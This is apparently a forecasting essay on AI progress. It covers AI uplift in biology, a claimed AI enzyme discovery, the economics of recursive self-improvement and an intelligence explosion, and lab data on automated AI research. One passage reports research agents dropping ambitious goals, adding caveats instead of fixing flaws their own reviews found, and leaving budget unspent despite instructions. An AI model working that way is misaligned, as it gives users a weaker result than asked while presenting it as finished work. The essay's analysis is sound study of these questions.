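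The comparison group will also become harder to maintain. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show, and four people in the internet group still reported occasional use of AI tools. If future novices have years of experience with AI, researchers will have to decide whether "without AI" means what such people could do in 2020 or what they can do with the tools everyone already has. The measured uplift depends on that choice, so a trend across trials could come partly from a changing baseline.

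### Discoveries checked in the laboratory

Results from novices are weak evidence of how much AI can help trained researchers, who can recognise a bad suggestion and know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues cite this expertise as a reason their results differ from recent demonstrations in which AI systems helped trained scientists work faster.

Protein design gives some of the clearest numbers. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, with little human involvement after the initial prompt. More than 20% of the designs worked overall, but the success rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target.

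An average like this can mislead forecasters. If each design has an independent 20% chance of working, a researcher who tests 15 has a 96% chance of at least one success. But if the true rate for a target is zero, testing more designs doesn't help, and an improving average doesn't show when that target will become possible. Most of the targets were also standard in protein-design benchmarks, so Anthropic could compare its results with published ones, but the models may have seen relevant work in training.

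The best-known discovery claim came in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credited Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, and researchers first noticed it as an unusual repeating pattern in bacterial DNA.

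Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They picked out about 3,500 candidates, narrowed those to 20 and wrote a detailed report on each. One agent noticed a series of evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for one enzyme, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

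In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that Claude found the pattern by reading the DNA directly. Conventional searches sort sequences by features that researchers chose in advance, so they can miss patterns nobody thought to look for. Yoon and colleagues also traced the behaviour to signals inside Claude Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. Human scientists then showed experimentally that the repeats produce separate pieces of RNA when the virus carrying them infects bacteria.

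The laboratory work confirmed that the system is active but did not establish what it does. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. The claimed novelty was recognising that the repeats and a second protein of unknown function are parts of a larger system. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved, called the results interesting but preliminary and said they did not demonstrate gene editing. The work had not been peer reviewed.

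A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described the same system. According to Scripps News, he told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding". *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that his group had been sharing its research with Claude and that Claude's finding matched that research.

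Anthropic denies that Claude drew on Mestre's research and says it did not train the model on users' conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Claude had used the research. Researchers could check by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's conversations began. If that model also picked out the repeats, the conversations could not have been the source. A failure would be inconclusive, because the older model might be less capable.

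Even if Claude's search was fully independent, the Copenhagen group's account suggests that human experts could find the system too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* that a Stanford team had also independently described a comparable but distinct system. Anthropic estimates that the same analysis would have taken an expert weeks or months. The case is therefore better evidence that AI can speed up a search than that it can find things people can't.

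Faster searching doesn't speed up the experiments by the same amount. If a laboratory needed a month to investigate each of the 20 candidates, following up this one 21-hour search would take nearly two years. A better model could still save time by ranking the candidates for testing, but the laboratory would have to run the experiments to find out whether the ranking was good.

The announcement also describes one success without showing how often such searches fail. A forecaster would need the results of many searches, including failed ones, to estimate the success rate and see whether it rises from one model to the next.

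### Where Anthropic puts its models

Anthropic's two biology thresholds roughly correspond to helping novices and discovering something new. The lower one concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, in case the model had reached the lower threshold. Part of the evidence came from a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as plans written with only the internet, but the participants did no laboratory work. Hong's trial, whose participants were close to the people this threshold describes, began a month later, so Anthropic had to decide before anyone had measured the effect in the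 laboratory on a large scale. The later estimate of 1.42 from Hong's trial does not show that the precaution was unnecessary, because its interval includes a 2.5-fold effect.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Hong's trial can't test either judgement, because well-resourced groups can hire trained biologists. The enzyme search is closer to the abilities that matter for CB-2, since Mythos 5 found something in DNA that it had not been told to look for. But recognising a natural system whose function is still unknown is much easier than designing a biological system that works as intended, and no published series of experiments measures how quickly models are progressing from the first to the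 second.

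## Why self-improvement can break the trend used to forecast it

A model that gets better at AI research can help build its own successor, which may then do more of the work on the model after that. This feedback between how capable AI systems are and how fast they improve is called recursive self-improvement. A forecaster who extends a line through METR's time horizons or the ECI gets the slope mostly from years in which people did nearly all the research. That slope stays the same even if more capable models speed up the research.

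Some writers use "self-improvement" for any help AI gives to its own development, and others only for full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask instead whether there would be a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster even if nobody adds researchers or computers. The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as years of advances compressed into months or less.

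### Research effort and what it buys

Algorithmic progress raises software efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Researchers produce these gains and tend to find the easy ones first. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever larger research effort.

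A number called r measures the balance between effort and difficulty. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles once. To double efficiency, cumulative effort must grow to 2.7 times its current level if r is 0.7, but only 1.6 times if r is 1.5.

A forecaster can't work out r from a chart of past efficiency alone. Suppose efficiency has tripled every year. If research effort also tripled each year, r is 1. If effort grew ninefold a year, r is 0.5, and if it only doubled, r is about 1.6. All three histories produce the same straight line, so the forecaster also needs a record of research effort. Even with that record, the forecaster must separately estimate how much effort AI will supply, because r measures only what effort achieves.

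Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that AI labour is proportional to software efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the workforce is twice as large. Therefore

length of the next doubling / length of this one = 2^(1/r) / 2

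Each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last at r = 0.7, and about 0.79 times as long at r = 1.5. The table shows the total time in months if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doublings of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 28 | 24 | 22 |
| 3 | 50 | 36 | 29 |
| 5 | 119 | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | 642 | 120 | 52 |

With r = 0.7, progress slows down even when AI improves itself without human help. Self-improvement doesn't lead to an intelligence explosion if ideas get harder to find fast enough, although the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to one.

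With r = 1.5, the total never exceeds about 58 months, however many doublings are added. This limit is not a forecast, because reaching it would require infinite efficiency. Every useful calculation needs some minimum amount of computing, so r would have to fall at some point. Well before then, from the eighth doubling onwards, the idealised model requires efficiency to double in less than three months, but a large training run can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues point out. Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore has parameters for the distance to software's limits and for the diminishing returns to adding researchers who work in parallel.

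The early rows are more useful to a forecaster. The slowest and fastest cases are 49 years apart after ten doublings but six months apart after two, and an ordinary error in measuring efficiency could hide a six-month difference.

### When AI does only part of the work

AI doesn't yet do all of AI research, and the work it doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so research goes about 3.6 times faster. If AI speeds up only 50% of the work tenfold, research goes about 1.8 times faster.

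*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains that make AI cheaper to use on tasks it can already do from gains that shrink the share of tasks only people can do. The distinction matters a lot once AI does most of the work. If AI does 80% of the work at ten times human speed, the overall speed-up is 3.6. Making AI ten times faster again on the same tasks raises the speed-up to 4.8. Automating half of the remaining human work instead, at the original tenfold speed, raises it to 5.3, and automating all of it would raise it to 10.

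Much of the speed-up from automation can therefore come late, and a trend fitted while people still did half the work would barely reflect it. The delay could be long if the remaining tasks are hard to automate. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but they acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress.

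### Can more thinking replace more computers?

Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, but it doesn't give the company more chips to test their ideas on. If the extra researchers can make up for this by designing better experiments and picking ideas more carefully, they will keep speeding up progress. But if every promising idea needs a large training run, most of the researchers will be waiting for chips.

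Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is roughly the percentage by which companies increase research compute per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Their model has three cases:

- If σ is above 1, labour can stand in for compute, and r only has to exceed 1 for an explosion.
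- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research spending has to exceed 1. With spending split evenly, r would have to exceed 2.
- If σ is below 1, labour without more compute can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that a fixed number of human researchers could cause one too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

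The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give a σ of 2.58, well inside the range where an explosion is possible.

But leading models also grew. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the leading model's training run, the relevant quantity is the number of such experiments a company can afford, and their price rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

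The same 27 observations thus support opposite conclusions, and the second estimate has an especially weak foundation. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although it is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI later estimated from OpenAI's spending that only about 10% of the company's 2024 research and development compute went to final training runs. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, the regression would absorb the error and neither estimate would change, but a ratio that changed over the years could make both estimates wrong.

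Even if σ is below 1, the possible speed-up varies widely. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* estimates that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold if σ were 0.83 (the essay uses a related parameter, ρ = −0.2). With equal weights on labour and compute, the standard formula gives a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 32 at σ = 0.83, 4 at σ = 0.67 and 2 at σ = 0.5. A thirtyfold speed-up would compress a year of progress into less than two weeks, so the existence of a ceiling would hardly matter to anyone planning safeguards.

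The disagreement is about how large an experiment must be to be useful. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's scaling laws already use small models to predict how large ones will perform, and AI researchers might find better ways to do this. More efficient software also reduces the compute that a given kind of experiment needs. But *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate.

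A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. That could mean progress would stall if compute stopped growing. But Cunningham and colleagues observe that researchers may have concentrated on methods for large runs because they expected compute to keep growing, and might have found other improvements if they had expected it to stop. We can't distinguish these explanations from the historical record, because compute never stopped growing.

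### The case that r exceeds 1

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone. Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, make a more recent version of the argument using estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else limited progress.

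That timing depends heavily on the starting pace. In the idealised model with r = 1.5, progress becomes ten times faster after about 4.4 times the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes 12 months, progress reaches that speed after about 52 months. For it to do so in 18 months, the first doubling has to take about four months.

The estimates of r also come from a period when the number of researchers and their computing power grew together. If compute contributed a lot to the gains in that period, adding researchers alone will achieve less. If σ is exactly 1 and spending is split evenly, even an r of 1.9 falls just short of the required 2. Ho and Whitfill consider the data and assumptions behind the debate shakier than most people realise. So their estimates make an explosion after full automation a serious possibility, but don't show that it is the most likely result.

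### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues looked at the present instead, when AI does only part of the research. In their model, the strength of the feedback is the product of three quantities:

strength = r × (increase in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per increase in efficiency)

Progress accelerates on its own if the product exceeds 1. They set r to 1, assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They set the last term to 6.5, because a model's ECI rises by about 6.5 points when its effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). To reach the threshold, each ECI point would therefore have to increase research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

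To see how close that is, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. That is 9% per point over the 16 points, and they conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough".

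The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, and METR's survey of technical workers gave a figure of 1.4 to 2. The value of r is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all parts of development are counted. If effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1. The table applies their formula to a range of assumptions.

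| Total gain in research effort over 16 ECI points | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.84 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1, so the conclusion that the feedback was too weak over that period is fairly robust. Even the fourfold row overstates the feedback, because making researchers more productive doesn't give them more chips. If salaries are a third of research costs and σ is 1, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies total effort by only about 1.6.

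Recent points may have raised research productivity by more than the 16-point average. If the first eight points made research 1.3 times as productive and the last eight multiplied that by 3.1, the total gain would still be fourfold, but each of the last eight points would have added about 15%, roughly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point has grown over time.

Their value for r has a related weakness. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort gives r only while efficiency grows at a steady rate, and strong feedback would change that rate. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may already be growing much faster than the assumed threefold a year. In a METR note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call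 the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback under partial automation, while the case for an explosion concerns what happens once AI does all the research, so Chan and colleagues can accept that estimate and still take an explosion seriously. They agree that productivity gains had not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

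### Naam's more sceptical estimate

Naam estimates that the feedback is much further from the threshold and would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham's formula, that corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. With r = 1, AI would have multiplied total research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points, compared with 4 in the more favourable calculation. This is plausible given the survey results and the cost of computers.

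Naam's evidence includes OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, on which models worked unaided much less reliably than benchmarks suggested. Those records are closer to real research than benchmarks are, but they measure how often a model finishes a task alone, and a model that often needs help can still save its users a lot of time. They also can't show the gain from further automation, which was the main point of the 80% example.

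Naam also distinguishes autonomous self-improvement from accelerating progress. He expects AI systems to eventually improve themselves without human help, but with diminishing returns, as in the r = 0.7 column, unless somebody makes a major conceptual breakthrough. His estimate is a reasonable reading of how weak the feedback has been so far, but less reliable evidence of its future strength. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

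### Spurts that look like explosions

A real acceleration could also lead a forecaster to overestimate later progress. AI will probably help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new architectures, which take longer to evaluate. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a temporary spurt. If code uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity, for example, AI can at most double its efficiency. Until it reaches that limit, progress might speed up as it would at the start of an intelligence explosion.

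Progress could also accelerate in AI research and closely related skills, where feedback is quick, but not in biology. If better coding and mathematics made the ECI rise faster, a forecaster could easily predict dangerous biological abilities too early.

Better data would narrow the disagreement. The most direct experiment would randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and compute. This is expensive, though a company could use AI labour in place of people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the last of these.

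## What AI laboratories' records show about automated research

Until late 2026, estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research relied mostly on public test scores and what staff said about their own productivity. Then Anthropic let METR examine internal data for eleven weeks, and OpenAI published two reports on how often its agents complete real research tasks. The results seem to conflict. Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, apparently with a lot of help from AI, but OpenAI's agents still complete no more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

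### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and internal surveys, and they held about 15 interviews. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and METR published the rest on 5 November. Mowshowitz quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

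On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year's progress on benchmarks equalled that of October 2023 to October 2025. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. If the doubled pace lasts, a forecaster who still uses the old slope will expect each later milestone to take twice as long as it does.

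Outsiders could not have measured this fully, because some of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. Three of these, which METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Three more models in four months are weak evidence for distinguishing a lasting change of slope from a second jump, but they show that a trend line through released models is several months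 out of date.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it calls this number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and secondarily by working entirely on its own.

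Anthropic's staff gave much larger figures in informal Slack polls. Those using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Still, a twelvefold gain is compatible with a doubled pace, since making 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged would make the whole job about twice as fast.

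In a broader survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects this is because they were thinking of its earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

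### Other explanations for the faster pace

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. The redactions mostly affect the 80% figure, because readers can compare the index growth with public benchmark scores, but outsiders cannot repeat the attribution to AI. Even METR's team disagreed about how to interpret the data.

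The choice of baseline is another weakness. METR says Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Suppose the industry's best models gain 14 points a year, and a company that starts five points behind them draws level within a year. The company gains 19 points, about 1.4 times the industry's pace, even though the industry's best models are improving no faster than before.

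Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but left open how much of the gain came from AI. This is compatible with METR's finding about compute, because that finding concerns training compute and a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. Part of the disagreement may be about labels, since money spent on running AI agents is both a growing input and a use of AI.

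A forecast needs to distinguish acceleration that depends on spending from acceleration that depends on AI, because the first will fade when spending grows more slowly, while better models may keep strengthening the second. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would be major bottlenecks over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

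METR also points out that the index measures tasks whose results are easy to verify, and may exaggerate the improvement in other work. OpenAI's records are useful here because they cover whatever tasks its researchers gave to agents.

### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

In its November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks on their own.

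| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' average success rates varied widely between kinds of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference systems, which run finished models. TechRadar also gives success rates for broader categories of work, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

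OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. This could in principle explain all of it. Suppose agents always succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If 26% of the delegated tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 23%. If 72% are routine, the rate is 46%, even though the agents have not improved. Such a large shift towards routine work seems unlikely. An earlier report from September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), says researchers were assigning agents more complex and longer-running tasks, which suggests a shift the other way. If so, the success rates understate the improvement. OpenAI could check by giving the October agents a sample of the March tasks.

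The amount of work agents do has grown much faster than their success rate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day. But agent hours are an input, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that research output rises in proportion. Among researchers who ran experiments, the number per person reached a record in August, but available compute had also increased substantially by then, so the record cannot be attributed entirely to the agents.

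OpenAI tried to measure the value of its AI agents by asking staff what they would give up to keep them for three months. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation answered. The median answers were 40% of the team's staff and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute.

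Someone who would give up 40% of the staff to keep the agents believes that the remaining 60% with agents would achieve at least as much as the full team without them. If output were proportional to staff, the agents would multiply it by about 1.7. If people and compute contribute equally to research, as in the middle case of Whitfill and Wu's model, losing 40% of the staff lowers output by only 23%, and the agents multiply output by only 1.3. The answer about compute implies a factor of 1.2. These estimates rest on guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest a much smaller effect than the productivity polls at Anthropic do.

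### Naam's comparison of real tasks with the benchmark trend

Naam uses the records to test forecasts based on METR's time horizons. He calculates that models have an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. (Google DeepMind published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, but for only one period.) Extrapolating from capability scores would have given horizons of about 9 and 6 hours, which are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts badly misrepresent what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

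OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Each month's two rates are enough to fit the curve METR uses to estimate time horizons, if tasks in the shorter group are assumed to take 2.8 hours and those in the longer group 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
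| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure for 80% success matches Naam's, although he first adjusted OpenAI's data upwards for ambiguous tasks, impossible tasks and faulty tools. A curve fitted to two points is very rough, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data. But the table shows that the comparison with METR depends heavily on the chosen success rate. At 50%, the horizon on real tasks grew only somewhat more slowly than METR's, which doubles every 3.6 months, and most of the evidence for a widening gap comes from the 80% figures.

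An 80% horizon is also a fragile statistic for real work, because some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. An agent must then succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Given the slope of the March curve, this cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would be without the bad requests. If 20% of requests were impossible, no improvement in the model could produce an 80% horizon. Naam was right to adjust for this, but a small change in the adjustment can change his result a lot.

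The two scales also use different people as the standard. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, and the full tenfold difference between experts and METR's testers applies, the unexplained gap is 3.3-fold for OpenAI and 4.1-fold for Google. At the pace METR currently measures, models would close gaps of that size in six or seven months. Naam considers even the tenfold difference too small to make the benchmark forecasts accurate. That is true of their exact figures, but the remaining gap matters less for a forecast of dates.

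The estimated horizon also depends heavily on whether assisted successes count. OpenAI's headline rates count only tasks that agents finish on their own. The September report found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. If agents complete 35% of such tasks alone and another 35% with some help, the total is 70%, and a curve through that point with October's slope would have a 50% horizon of about 20 hours instead of 2.2. METR gives its agents no such help, so the 2.2-hour figure is fairer for comparing autonomy, while the 20-hour figure is closer to what a company gains when it keeps researchers available to help.

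How much the gap delays the forecast date depends on whether the gap stays the same. The table shows how long it would take, from autumn 2026, to reach an 80% horizon of one work-month (167 hours).

| Assumption | Horizon now | Doubling time | Time to a work-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark extrapolation | 8.8 hours | 3.6 months | 15 months |
| OpenAI's tasks, constant gap | 16 minutes | 3.6 months | 33 months |
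| OpenAI's tasks, half the benchmark pace | 16 minutes | 7.2 months | 67 months |
| OpenAI's tasks, pace from March to October | 16 minutes | 19 months | 15 years |

If the 33-fold gap stays constant, it delays every milestone by the same 18 months. If it grows, the trend line for real tasks is flatter, and the delay increases with the length of the target task. Naam's argument for a slow future therefore depends much more on how fast the gap grows than on its current size.

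The growth rate is the least certain part. OpenAI has data for less than a year, and it changed its method between the two reports. Researchers also tend to give better agents harder work. If October's four-hour tasks were harder than March's, the recorded horizon would grow slowly even while the agents improved quickly. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are tidier than real research.

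### Work that a program can check, and work that needs judgement

Because reinforcement learning depends on automatic checks, models may improve most at tasks that a program can grade. METR (2025) warns that benchmarks might overestimate how useful models are in practice if they leave out work whose quality a program can't easily judge, such as documentation.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work without automatic scoring. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute and model use to answer them. The agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

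The researchers spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When their own automated reviews found problems, many of which the human reviewers later raised too, the agents added caveats to the existing results. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, although the agents had instructions to use it.

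Two rejections are very weak evidence of how often agents would fail. By the formula for runs of failures, they rule out only success rates above 78%. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. The logs are better evidence, because they show the agents making similar mistakes on two questions. A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

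OpenAI's interviews also suggest that judgement is still mostly human. Pretraining researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the core ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with important insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. One pretraining researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

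The contrast between checkable and judgement-heavy work only partly explains the success rates in OpenAI's records. Agents succeeded at just 25% of tasks involving code for inference systems, which is fairly easy to test because it either runs correctly or doesn't. They succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, which are hard for a program to mark. Difficulty, unfamiliar internal software and the consequences of a mistake probably matter as well.

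METR found a similar limit in a contest with an entirely objective score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train the same language model as fast as possible, and 82 recorded improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the speedrun to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement, with the agent achieving more on smaller budgets and people on larger ones. The costs include human time, running the agent and compute for experiments.

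METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, to make training 1% faster, and that most of this time goes into ideas that fail. It gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. People would have sped it up by about 4% for $10,000. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

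The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original. The agents could measure every result within minutes, so they were not limited by a lack of feedback. They were good value for low-cost improvements, but then ran short of ideas that worked. METR is very unsure of its estimate of what the human work cost, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a large amount for the agents to be the better choice at $10,000.

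None of these studies provides a trend in models' judgement comparable to METR's trend in time horizons. Models still fell short of people on METR's November tests of judgement, and repeating those tests would show whether the gap is narrowing.

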